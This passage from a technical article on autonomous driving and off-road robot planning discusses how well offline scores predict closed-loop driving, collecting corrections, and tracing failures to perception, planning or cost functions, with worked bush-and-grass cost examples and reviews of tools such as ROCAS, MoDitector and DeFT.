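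A second experiment from the same group adapted a publicly released planner to a new car and city. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) recorded 13.2 km of human driving in a city centre and used part of it to train the planner, first to copy the driver and then with reinforcement learning. In one version, the reward was the score of each complete four-second plan. In another, the program carried out the start of the plan, updated the vehicle's position and speed, planned again from there, and scored the resulting motion. The camera images stayed as recorded.

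They then let each version drive through 90 four-second events in a simulation, where a video model generated the camera view as the car moved. The released planner had failed offline in half of these events.

| Training | Offline score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Copying the local driver | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then rewarding complete plans | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
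| Then rewarding motion with updated vehicle state | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| The same, with a reward for human-like speed changes | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version with the highest offline score had the lowest success rate. Its plans began about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was moving, and each new plan added a similar increase. If that continued through seven plans, the car would be going almost 5 m/s too fast. The offline score was barely sensitive to this error, because making the start of a human trajectory 1 m/s faster changed the trajectory's score by less than 0.001.

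The drop from 84.4% to 78.1% is only five or six events, although the reinforcement learning results are averages over three training runs. The gap of about 15 events between the versions with and without an updated vehicle state is more convincing. The reversal did not recur when Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data: rewarding complete plans raised success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%, and the version with an updated vehicle state and the human speed term reached 90.9%. So optimising an offline score can make driving worse, but does not always.

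### How well offline scores predict driving

Researchers doubted offline scores well before these experiments. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Better-chosen test data and error measures made the offline results considerably more informative.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Daniel Dauner and colleagues similarly found, in 2023, no meaningful correlation between the usual measures of distance from the human trajectory and closed-loop driving. It also reports that the system that ranked first offline in the 2023 nuPlan Challenge did poorly in closed-loop tests.

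Wang and colleagues collected published results for newer systems and compared them with scores from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between distance from the human trajectory and closed-loop score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since smaller errors should go with better driving, but this one is weak. With so few systems, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.6, so a strong relationship is still possible.

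NAVSIM's score, which is based on collisions and progress instead of distance from the human driver's path, predicted closed-loop results much better. Its rank correlation with closed-loop score across eight systems was 0.90, with a rough interval from 0.5 to 0.98. Even so, SafeDrive, which was best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, ranked third offline but fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its cautious driving, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and NAVSIM does not. They also warn that repeated runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points out of 100, and that most published scores come from a single run.

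A larger comparison, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), ran 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator and found almost no relationship between a planner's distance from the human trajectory and its closed-loop score. A NAVSIM-style offline score accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop score. The paper's method, which also tests each planner from positions that the human driver never reached, accounted for about 80%.

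The 83 planners ranged from cars that simply hold their speed to strong rule-based systems. Predicting a ranking across such a wide range is easier than telling which of two good planners is better, which is what a robot team usually needs to do. In the city-centre experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared the released planner with two retrained versions, event by event. Where the closed-loop outcomes differed, the score for complete plans favoured the better planner in only 43% and 49% of those events in the two comparisons. The score with an updated vehicle state did so in 73% and 69%.

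Offline results may be more useful than these figures suggest for teams that compare versions of one system. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Waymo, which found that offline error and closed-loop failures followed a predictable curve within one family of models, but not across families. By analogy, the validation loss may be more informative when two cost functions share perception software and a planner than when those differ too.

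All the closed-loop results in these three comparisons come from simulators. They show how well offline tests predict simulated driving, but give little evidence of how often a physical vehicle would fail.

### Collecting corrections where the robot drives

One remedy is to gather demonstrations in the places the robot itself reaches. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) describes DAgger, a method in which the learned policy collects training examples while a reference policy, such as a human driver, runs alongside it. The learned policy is then trained on what the expert would have done after the robot's mistakes. If it becomes as accurate in those situations as on the expert's route, the expected number of errors over T steps falls back to about εT.

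When a costmap robot goes wrong, an operator can take over and drive it back to a sensible route, or look at the recorded map afterwards and draw the route the robot should have taken from where it was. LEARCH can use either route as an ordinary demonstration. Drawing the route is safer and needs no quick reactions, but the operator can judge only from what the sensors recorded.

Corrections take longer to collect as the robot improves. In the off-road test by Triest and colleagues, the best setting needed 3 interventions on a 1.6 km course. At that rate, collecting 100 corrections would take about 53 km, or four and a half hours of driving with a safety driver on board. SafeDAgger, a variant from the 2016 paper, is meant to reduce the number of expert answers by using a separate safety policy to select a subset of the examples. Its tests took place in a racing game, where mistakes do no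 damage.

New costs can also send the robot to new places, so a team has to repeat the process after each round of training. Corrections don't cover terrain that the current robot avoids, even if a later version would drive into it. And because every correction begins with a failure, corrections can't be used to measure how often failures occur.

### Moving the starting point of a logged scene

A less demanding approach is to test what the robot would do if it were slightly off the recorded route. Cao and colleagues do this in two stages. The planner first plans the next four seconds from the recorded scene. It then plans again from several positions around where the human driver was after those four seconds. These positions are up to 2 m to either side and at intervals of 5 m along the road, with different headings and speeds. A program reconstructs the scene in 3D and generates the camera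 images for these positions in advance.

If s₁ is the score for the first plan and s₂ⁱ the score from new position i, the combined score is

$$s=s_1\sum_i \hat w_i\,s_2^{\,i}$$

The weights ŵ add up to 1 and are largest for the positions closest to where the first plan would have taken the car. If a planner drifts left, its score therefore depends mostly on how well it continues from positions on the left, and a failure far to the right hardly affects the score.

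The method needs about a sixth as many interactions with the environment as the closed-loop simulation, and separate computers can evaluate all the scenes at once. But someone first has to reconstruct every scene and discard the poor reconstructions. Cao and colleagues also remove starting positions that already break a rule, such as those off the road, so the test doesn't measure whether a planner can recover from them. The test includes only one round of deviation, so it can't detect errors that build up over minutes. In the comparison with nuPlan, the planners received the true positions of roads and vehicles, so the agreement between the two tests isn't evidence about the quality of the generated images.

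An even simpler method, used in the city-centre experiment, updates only the vehicle's position and speed and reuses the recorded images. One such run took 0.9 seconds of computing, compared with 17 seconds when the video model generated every image. The method works over a few seconds because the car stays close to the recorded route, so the recorded images remain roughly right.

A costmap makes this kind of test easy. Engineers can place the robot 1 or 2 m to the side on a recorded costmap and rerun the planner without generating any images. On a satellite map, they can start the robot anywhere. The test does not show how perception would change, because the features still come from the sensors' original viewpoint. The drive also contains no human route from the new position, so someone has to draw one or check whether the planned path is acceptable.

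### Simulation before the field

Closed-loop simulation lets errors build up over a whole drive without risk to the vehicle. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends backing any claim about a planner with at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. According to Wang and colleagues, running one model through CARLA takes hours and requires complex software.

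The results depend on how accurately the simulator models the sensors and vehicle. For a robot like Crusher, it would have to reproduce how laser beams pass through grass, how bushes bend and how wheels slip on mud. If its bushes are simpler than real ones, a cost function can do well in simulation and still assign the wrong costs to real bushes. Engineers can check part of this by running recorded human drives through the simulator. In the city-centre experiment, the human trajectory completed all 90 events, so the simulation was not causing failures by itself. This check cannot show whether the simulator misses failures that would happen on the road.

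Zhu and colleagues also used a closed-loop simulation, where the robot's choices affect its next view, when they found the reversals with exact playback. Closed-loop simulation alone is therefore not enough to show which planner is better. A team can guard against this by comparing the old and new cost functions under several plausible vehicle models, with different delays and amounts of wheel slip. Each added model requires another full set of runs, and the team has to measure the range of delays and slip on the real vehicle.

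## Finding the component that failed

A closed-loop test can show that a robot drives badly, but engineers then have to decide which component to repair. If the robot plans on a costmap, they can often decide from one failure's log and one path that would have been acceptable. An operator can supply that path by driving it or drawing it on the recorded map.

### Four checks on a logged failure

The engineers take one moment in the log and compare the path the robot chose with the acceptable path between the same two points.

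1. Compute the cost of both paths from the features that perception reported. If the acceptable path is cheaper, the planner failed to find it or the vehicle could not carry it out.
2. Otherwise, correct the features by hand and compute both costs again. If the acceptable path is now cheaper, perception is at fault.
3. If it still isn't cheaper, the cost function is at fault.
4. Train the cost function again with this case added, and let it take a more flexible form. If the conflict remains, suspect a missing feature or an inconsistent demonstration.

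Let P_a be the acceptable path, P_r the robot's path, F the features that perception reported and F′ the corrected ones. The first three checks then amount to

$$\text{fault}=\begin{cases}\text{planning} & \text{if } C(P_a;F)<C(P_r;F)\\ \text{perception} & \text{otherwise, if } C(P_a;F')<C(P_r;F')\\ \text{cost function} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The planning check amounts to asking whether the cost ratio is below 1, and it works whether or not the costs are right.

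In the grass-and-bush example, the robot takes the shortcut through 6 cells of grass and 2 of bush. The acceptable path is the expert's detour across 12 cells of grass. Each grass cell has a cost of 1, and each bush cell should have a cost of 4.

| Situation | Detour, as logged | Shortcut, as logged | Shortcut, features corrected | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush costs 2, features correct | 12 | 10 | 10 | Cost function |
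| Bush costs 4, both bushes read as grass | 12 | 8 | 14 | Perception |
| Bush costs 4, features correct | 12 | 14 | 14 | Planning |

If bush has a cost of 2, adding the detour to the training routes would raise the cost of bush above 3. No cost for bush could prevent the failure if perception labels both bushes as grass, because the costmap would then contain no bush.

In the last case, an engineer might raise the cost of bush to 40. The shortcut would then cost 86, but a planner that never evaluates the turn into the detour would still take the shortcut. The change would also do harm elsewhere, such as making the robot go the long way round at the gap in the hedge.

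Retraining can also fail. Suppose the same expert once drove through 6 cells of grass and 2 of bush rather than cross 9 cells of grass. That choice implies 6 + 2b < 9, so a bush cell must cost less than 1.5, but the detour implies that it costs more than 3. If the perception system outputs identical features for the bushes in both places, no function of those features can fit both choices. Photographs may show a woody thicket in one place and soft bracken in the other, in which case perception needs a feature for stiffness. If the two places look alike, the expert was probably inconsistent. The slack filter that Silver and colleagues used on Crusher's drives finds such conflicts automatically, but it doesn't identify which explanation is correct.

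A flexible function can also remove a conflict by memorising it. If the thicket was in shade, for example, the function may learn to assign a high cost to dark bushes. Engineers should therefore test the retrained costs on held-out drives before concluding that the old function was too simple.

### What the comparison needs

These checks use the path the robot planned, which may differ from the one it drove. If it planned the detour and then slid into the bushes, the fault is in steering or traction, and comparing costs will not show it. The engineers also have to add up costs exactly as the planner does. If two paths have similar totals, leaving out the extra cost of diagonal moves or the allowance for the vehicle's width can change which one comes out lower.

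If the planning check shows that the acceptable path had a lower cost than the one the planner chose, the engineers can rerun the search on the logged costmap with more time and a larger set of manoeuvres. If the planner now finds the acceptable path, the onboard search was too limited. If no manoeuvre leads onto that path, it may need a tighter turn than the vehicle can make, and the operator has to supply a different path.

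Comparing only two paths can miss a third with a lower cost. Suppose that, with corrected features, the detour costs 12 and the shortcut 14, but a route along a stream bed costs 11. The comparison correctly identifies a perception error, but the robot would have driven into the stream even with perfect perception. Rerunning the planner on the corrected costmap would reveal this.

Correcting features takes the most work. A person can see from a photograph that a cell contains a bush, but not what density the LiDAR should have measured there. Later readings from the same drive can help, because the sensors usually measure the ground better once the robot is closer. Engineers identify the cost function as the cause by ruling out the other components, so an engineer who overlooks a perception error will retrain costs that were right.

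### Replacing components in simulation

A log may show that several components were wrong without showing which error caused the failure. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The software detected her but kept changing its classification of her. Each change erased the record of her movement, and the software then predicted her path wrongly. An engineer can't tell from the log alone whether the prediction would have been right with a steady classification, or whether the planner could have handled a pedestrian who crossed there.

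To find which component caused a failure, their tool reruns the failed scenario in a simulator and replaces one component's output with a correct one. If the violation disappears, the tool reports that component as the cause. The simulator holds the true position and future movement of every object, so the tool can replace the outputs of perception, prediction and localisation (the component that estimates where the car is). To replace control, it moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory.

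Wan and colleagues know of no such replacement for planning, which would have to guarantee the best plan within a car's reaction time. The tool therefore replaces all the other components at once. If the violation remains, planning is the cause. If the violation disappears, the tool replaces the other components one at a time until it finds one whose replacement alone prevents the violation.

The tool then looks for the output that led to the violation, out of the 600 to 1,200 that each component produces in a typical test. For perception and the other replaceable components, it finds the last output whose correction would still have prevented the violation, because errors about distant objects often disappear as the car gets closer. For planning, it selects the first plan that breaks a driving rule, since the planner may have no safe option left after that. Engineers can use the same reasoning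 to choose which moment of a costmap log to examine.

Wan and colleagues tested the tool on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They used eight real bugs and inserted 39 faults into perception, prediction, planning, control and localisation. The tool identified the right component every time and the right output in every case but one, an inserted control fault where it was less than a second off. The paper reports an accuracy of over 98% for single outputs, although its list of faults implies 46 out of 47, or 97.9%.

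Seven of the eight real bugs were in planning, so a tool that always answered "planning" would have got seven right. Even with all eight answers correct, the tool's error rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. The inserted faults make the test broader, but the researchers chose them by hand, and both the tool and the test are based on the assumption that only one component is faulty. Speed is the clearer benefit, since the tool took about 3 minutes for planning bugs and up to 21 minutes for other faults, while an experienced member of the team commonly needs half a day or more to understand one drive.

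Wan, Huai and colleagues illustrate the elimination in *Demo* with a car that stops permanently because of two obstacles beside the road. The car still doesn't move after the tool has replaced everything except planning, which shows only that the fault is somewhere in planning. In the longer paper, they compared the code that ran during a failed plan with the code that ran during a successful one, which narrowed the search from 400,000 lines to 53. Those lines included the cause, a fixed setting for how much room the car needs beside an obstacle. This setting weighs caution against progress, much as a cost function does.

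### Errors that cause no failure

Finding an error in a component does not prove that the error caused the failure. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added random errors to one component at a time in 100 successful simulated drives. Errors of up to 20% in the boxes drawn around detected objects caused a failure in 6% of the drives. Shifting the predicted positions of other vehicles by up to 0.5 m caused a failure in 17%, and shifting the planned path by up to 0.2 m caused one in 15%.

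For a robot that uses a costmap, engineers can recompute the path costs after correcting the features to check whether the perception error explains the failure. If perception misread a bush that lies on neither of the paths being compared, correcting it leaves the cost of both paths unchanged, and the engineers have to look for another cause.

MoDitector searches for simulated collisions in which exactly one component was wrong in the half second before impact. It checks detection by comparing detected objects with the real ones. It checks prediction by comparing predicted movements with the real ones, after allowing for detection errors so that they aren't counted as prediction errors. It checks control by comparing the car's movement with the plan. It counts the planner as faulty if the planned path runs into a detected object at its predicted position.

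In Pylot, an open-source driving system, MoDitector found about 217 such collisions, compared with 79 for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues checked the attributions by replacing the faulty component's outputs with correct ones and rerunning each collision. This prevented 89% of the collisions attributed to perception, 89% of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control.

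The perfect result for planning is weak evidence because the "correct" output was to brake immediately, which can prevent a collision whatever its cause. The planner check also cannot detect a bad preference. For example, a robot that pushes through bushes instead of taking a short detour may never hit anything that counts as an obstacle, and an emergency stop would not get it to its goal.

### Tracing an accident to a setting

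In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) look for the individual setting that caused an accident. They studied 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, some in Apollo and some in a research system called LAV.

ROCAS replays an accident and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, such as slowing another car or removing a truck. It then compares the messages between components in the runs with and without the accident to find the component whose output diverged first. Finally, it searches for the smallest change to that component's settings that prevents the accident. This change must not alter how the car drove beforehand, which rules out setting the car's speed to zero.

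Apollo has 1,114 settings, 222 of them in planning. Searching only one component's settings took 1.7 hours on average, whereas searching all of them found nothing in 12 hours. ROCAS identified a setting for 10 of the 12 accident types. In the other two, vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or behind, or the car had no feasible route. Feng and colleagues attribute these accidents to abilities that Apollo lacks.

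Some of the planning settings act like costs. In one type of accident, the car hit an oncoming truck while turning left, and raising the minimum distance for overtaking from 10 to 40 prevented the collision. In another, the car stopped behind two vehicles although it had room to pass between them, and reducing the required sideways gap from 0.6 to 0.2 let it through. Wan and colleagues found that this same setting caused the failure of the car that would not move.

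ROCAS can identify these settings because engineers wrote each one by hand for a particular purpose. A learned cost function may have thousands of weights, most of which mean nothing on their own. Many small changes to the weights could keep a robot out of the bushes in one place, so finding one of them would explain little about the failure.

A change that prevents an accident also doesn't prove that the old setting was wrong. In LAV, the vision model gave a braking probability of about 0.2 because of a red truck in a roundabout, and the car stopped because the threshold for braking was 0.1. ROCAS identifies the threshold as the cause, and raising it to 0.2 prevents the stop, but an engineer could equally attribute the stop to the vision model's misclassification of the truck as a red light. In another type of accident, the car stopped for the wrong traffic light. ROCAS suggested a threshold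 of 0.9, which might make the car ignore red lights it should stop for. Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on 200 further cases, and the car completed its task more often than with the old settings. But those cases were slight variations of the original runs, so they may not have included many ordinary red lights.

Changing a cost can also hide a perception error. If perception classifies one of the two bushes as grass, the shortcut costs 11 and the robot takes it. Raising the cost of bush from 4 to 6 brings the shortcut to 13, so the robot takes the detour even though the bush is still misclassified. The four checks avoid this by correcting the features before anyone changes the costs.

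### When a rerun ends differently

All these tools rerun a failure with something changed, but a simulated failure may disappear even when nothing has changed. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 658 simulated collisions in Apollo and repeated each scenario nine times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 happened every time.

In one scenario, the car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. If an engineer replaces the perception component and reruns this scenario once, the car has about an 80% chance of avoiding the collision even if perception had nothing to do with it. The chance of avoiding it in every run by luck alone falls below 5% only after 14 runs. Wan and colleagues also suggest running a scenario several times and combining the results.

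Apollo's planner gives the same output for the same input, but results vary because messages from the other components reach it at slightly different times. DeFT records those messages and works out which ones the planner used for each plan. It then replays them to the planner in the original order, because the planner also keeps information from one plan to the next.

Rerunning the planner on its recorded inputs reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 plans exactly, while rerunning whole scenarios reproduced about 1,100 on average. It also reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions every time. Engineers can therefore use the recorded inputs to check whether a change to the planner removes a faulty plan. Reproducing the plan doesn't show whether the planner was at fault, though, because a sound planner given a wrong prediction may also produce a plan that ends in a collision.

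### Separating the costs from the search

None of these tools separates the cost function from the rest of the planner. The substitution tool, MoDitector and DeFT's tests all treat planning as one component. ROCAS examines settings within the planner, but only hand-written ones.

Planner errors are easier to separate from cost function errors on a robot with a costmap, because the costmap records what the cost function produced before the search began. Wan and colleagues lacked a perfect planner partly because a car has so little time to react. With a recorded costmap, engineers can replace the onboard planner with an exhaustive search that takes as long as it needs to find the lowest-cost path across the grid. If the search returns an acceptable path that the vehicle could have driven, the onboard planner was at fault. If it returns the same bad path, the problem is in the costmap, and engineers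 can correct the features to find out whether perception or the cost function caused it.

To find the component that failed, engineers need the robot to log the features, the costmap, its position and the chosen path for every planning cycle. If it logs only sensor data and steering commands, they have to reconstruct the rest, and timing differences may give them a costmap that the planner never used.

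There is no perfect version of the cost function to substitute, because the only reference is a person's judgement that another path would have been acceptable.

### How engineers assign causes in the field

Engineers often assign causes to failures on real roads by studying the log, because no simulator supplies the correct outputs there. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues did this in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (2026) for a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Over four days in September 2025, the van drove itself for 236 km on city streets, rural roads and a highway. A safety driver or remote operator had to take control 30 times, or about once every 8 km.

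| Primary cause | Number | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | Lost track of an object (8), misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | Stuck behind parked vehicles (6), did not allow for hidden traffic (2) |
| Safety driver | 6 | 20% | Took over unnecessarily |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% | Lost the connection between software and vehicle |
| Localisation | 1 | 3.3% | Position wrong by about 2 m |

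An expert reviewed the recordings after the rides, worked out the chain of events for each case and chose one primary cause. Nobody replaced a component's output to check whether that would have prevented the failure. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings don't include what the safety drivers could have explained, and they don't report whether a second expert would have chosen the same causes.

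These figures depend heavily on where the boundary between perception and planning is set. In six cases, the van got stuck behind parked vehicles because the planner could not distinguish them from a queue of traffic. Seegert and colleagues attribute these cases to planning, but they suggest hazard lights, brake lights and nearby pedestrians as possible clues. A planner needs those clues as input, so another expert could attribute all six cases to missing features. If perception were responsible for supplying those features, its share would rise from 40% to 60%, and planning's would fall from 26.7% to 6.7%.

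The sample is also small. Even if the expert was right about every case, the 95% interval is about 25% to 58% for perception's share and about 14% to 44% for planning's. Those intervals treat the cases as independent, but all six parked-vehicle cases happened on the last part of the route. The study is weak evidence that perception fails more often than planning, even for this van.

A component's success rate on its own task can also be misleading. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without anyone taking over because of the light, but the other four accounted for a third of the interventions attributed to perception.

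Unnecessary interventions like those six can also mislead engineers diagnosing a costmap robot. Suppose a nervous operator takes over and drives a long way round some harmless grass. If the engineers log this as a failure and treat the operator's route as the acceptable path, that route will not have a lower cost than the robot's own path, and correcting the features will not change the result. The engineers will then conclude that the cost function failed, and retraining it will teach the robot to avoid grass. Before running the checks, they should therefore ask someone to judge whether the robot's own path was acceptable.

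## When the blame cannot be divided

When engineers run the four checks on a logged failure, they test perception before the cost function. This works if only one component is faulty, but if two are, their conclusion about the cause can depend on which one they correct first.

### Two faults at once

Suppose the robot has learned a cost of 2.5 for bush, although the expert's value is 4, and its perception system misclassifies one of the two bushes on the shortcut as grass. The costmap then shows 7 cells of grass and 1 of bush, so the shortcut costs 9.5. The detour costs 12, so the robot takes the shortcut and drives through the bushes.

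If the engineers correct the features, the shortcut's cost is 6 + 5 = 11, which is still lower than the detour's, so they blame the cost function. If they had instead started by raising the cost of bush to 4 and left the features alone, the shortcut's cost would have been 7 + 4 = 11, and they would have blamed perception. The robot goes round the bushes only after both repairs, which together raise the shortcut's cost to 14, so the engineers blame whichever component they test last.

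At a place where the way round is only 10 cells long, the same two faults mislead in the opposite direction.

| Repair | Cost of shortcut | Route chosen, 12-cell detour | Route chosen, 10-cell detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | shortcut | shortcut |
| Perception only | 11 | shortcut | detour |
| Cost of bush only | 11 | shortcut | detour |
| Both | 14 | detour | detour |

With the 10-cell detour, either repair is enough, so the component that the engineers test first gets the blame.

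The effects of the two repairs aren't additive either. Each repair alone raises the cost of the shortcut by 1.5, but together they raise it by 4.5, which is 1.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 1.5 appears because restoring the missing bush adds more to the path's cost when bush has the right cost. There is no reason to attribute that amount to perception rather than to the cost function.

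In practice, the engineers don't know that the right cost is 4, but they can infer from the expert's other choices that it is between 3 and 4.5. The diagnosis at the 12-cell detour is the same anywhere in that range, because correcting the cost alone never brings the shortcut's total above 11.5, while correcting both always brings it above 12.

If the engineers blame the cost function and retrain it on this case, the robot may drive correctly for the wrong reason. The logged features contain only one bush, so the detour has the lower cost only when 7 + b is more than 12. Training therefore raises b, the cost of bush, above 5, which is too high, and the perception fault remains.

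### Costs that make up for bad perception

The same thing can happen in ordinary training, without a failure to prompt it. Suppose perception always misreads one bush in every two as grass, and nobody has noticed. The expert takes the detour when it is 12 cells long and drives through the bushes when the detour is 16. A bush cost of 6 reproduces both choices, because the shortcut appears to cost 7 + 6 = 13. The robot would also pass a test on held-out drives with similar choices, since the replay uses the same faulty perception software.

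Then someone repairs perception. Both bushes now appear on the costmap, so the shortcut costs 6 + 12 = 18 and the robot takes the 16-cell detour. The expert, for whom the shortcut costs 14, would have driven through. No single bush cost would have worked both before and after the repair, because the two choices require a cost between 5 and 9 before it and between 3 and 5 after it. An engineer who sees the robot drive worse right after a perception update is likely to suspect the update, even though it was correct.

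A cost can make up for an error only if the error is consistent. If perception mistook each bush for grass at random half the time, a quarter of these thickets would look like pure grass and another quarter would appear correctly. With a bush cost of 6, the robot would choose wrongly at a quarter of the 12-cell detours and a quarter of the 16-cell ones.

Wulfmeier and colleagues observed this kind of compensation on their converted golf cart. They introduced a 1° error in the assumed pitch of one of its two laser scanners. At 15 m, this shifts a reading up or down by about 26 cm, so the two scanners give different heights for the same piece of ground. The hand-made cost function treated a large variation in height within a cell as an obstacle, so it filled the path ahead with false obstacles.

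At the strict cost limit that rejected every invented collision path, misaligning the scanners raised the share of human-driven routes that the hand-made function wrongly rejected from 44% to 97%. The learned function's share rose from 21% to 53%. Even with misaligned scanners, the learned function predicted routes closer to the drivers' routes than the hand-made function did with aligned scanners. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a network can learn to treat the false obstacles as passable because people often drove over them, as long as its input still distinguishes them from real walls.

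That explanation implies that the network had trained on misaligned data, although the paper does not say so outright. If so, the comparison favours the learned function, because it could adapt to the fault and nobody retuned the hand-made one. An engineer who knew about the tilt could have made the hand-made function tolerate more height variation at long range, or corrected the angle. The learned function also compensated only partly, since with the misaligned scanner it rejected more drivable routes than the hand-made function had with a correctly aligned one.

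Whether this counts as robustness depends on whether the scanner stays tilted. If it does, the learned costs keep a vehicle usable that would otherwise barely move. If a mechanic straightens it, the network receives data unlike the data it adapted to, much as the robot with a bush cost of 6 did after the perception repair. Wulfmeier and colleagues do not report testing that change. Engineers could test it on recorded drives by recomputing the features with the correct angle and keeping the learned costs fixed.

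Compensation also makes the fault harder to notice. The team will probably check a vehicle's sensors the same day if it suddenly rejects almost every path, but a vehicle that only becomes more hesitant may run for months with a tilted scanner. Every cost function the team trains in that time will depend on the tilt.

### Repairs that make the system worse

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measures how components depend on each other in a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the picture best.

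Paid online workers corrected each component's output by hand, for example by deleting a wrong word from the detector's list. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected output, and other workers judged the final captions for 1,000 pictures.

| Output corrected by people | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
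| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, whether or not the objects had also been corrected. Differences of about one percentage point on 1,000 pictures could be chance, but individual cases show how a correct repair can make a caption worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person instead, which was less accurate than the original.

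Nushi and colleagues explain that such reversals can occur when engineers have tuned a later component to suppress the errors of an earlier one. A bush cost of 6 compensates in the same way for a perception system that misses half the bushes.

In other cases, every component was partly wrong. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed the word "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an unlikely sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the three components' contributions to the error.

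On average, though, the effects of the repairs nearly added up. Fully repairing each of the three components separately raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, while repairing all three together raised it by 29.1. A team that looked only at averages could conclude that the components were nearly independent and miss the pictures where one repair undid another.

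The system's designers had expected the detector to offer the largest improvement, but the reranker did. This is partly because the reranker comes last in the chain, so a person who picks the best caption in its place also hides earlier mistakes. Replacing a robot's planner with a human driver would similarly make planning look responsible for many perception errors.

The full set of corrections cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with building better components. The method needs outputs that people can read and correct. This is easier with a list of words than with a robot's terrain features, since few people could say what laser density a bush should have produced.

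### Why a good perception score proves little

Perception's scores on its own tests may not help engineers divide the blame for a failure. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) shows that a planner can fail even when perception scores almost perfectly.

Researchers simulated five driving situations with two planners and searched for the smallest perception errors that would cause a collision. They first hid another car from the planner completely, then shortened the time it was hidden until the collision only just happened. They then restored more of the missing detections at random and added small errors in position and direction, keeping each change that raised the perception score without preventing the collision.

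For a left turn across traffic, the search ended with one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 cm. The score, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it places them, was 0.98 out of 1. Across the situations, most of the errors that caused collisions scored above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's scores on real driving data. For following another car in a lane, however, the search found only errors with clearly lower scores.

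These errors may be rare. When Sadeghi and colleagues altered them slightly at random, most of the collisions disappeared. They had also tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical errors caused no collision in any situation. But even if those samples had not been used for tuning, 100 collision-free runs would rule out only failure rates above about 3%. They acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate how often such errors would occur on the road.

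It is also unclear which component is at fault in the left turn. Perception was off by a few centimetres and missed one detection, and the planner could not handle those errors. An engineer can call this a planning fault only if the team decided beforehand how much perception error the planner must tolerate. Without such a limit, the perception and planning teams can each truthfully say that the other's component could have prevented the crash.

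A different approach is to score each perception error by its consequences for the planner. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, point out that the amount an error changes the robot's path can be a misleading measure of its harm. A car that detects a traffic cone where there is none may make a long detour but lose only a little time. If the car places a real cone slightly too far to one side, it may swerve only a little and hit the cone.

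They instead measure how the error changes the planner's preference between two actions. Let U(s, a) be the utility of action a in situation s, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Let p be the true distribution of situations and q the one that perception reports. For the truly best action a* and an alternative a, the change in preference is

$$\Delta=\Big(\mathbb{E}_q[U(s,a^*)]-\mathbb{E}_q[U(s,a)]\Big)-\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[U(s,a^*)]-\mathbb{E}_p[U(s,a)]\Big)$$

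In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car 2 m wide can drive straight on or brake hard. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5, and driving on safely 0. The cone is at the left edge of the road, so driving on is better by 5. Perception reports it in front of the car, which makes braking appear better by 5, so Δ is −10. If perception had put the cone at the right edge, its position error would have been larger but Δ would have been 0. Li and Yang use this distinction to split any error into a part that affects the choice between the two actions and a part that doesn't.

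This is a better guide to which perception errors matter than a general accuracy score, but it depends on the planner's utility function being correct. Suppose that perception reads both bushes on the shortcut as grass. With a bush cost of 4, the detour's advantage changes from 2 to −4, so the error counts as 6. With a learned cost of 2, it counts as only 2. If the robot has learned that bush costs the same as grass, the error counts as 0, and a perception system that cannot recognise bushes gets a perfect result. A faulty cost function can therefore hide a perception fault from this test. One precaution is to repeat the calculation across the range of bush costs that fit the demonstrations. Here that range is 3 to 4.5, so the error counts as between 4 and 7.

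### The demonstrator's planning

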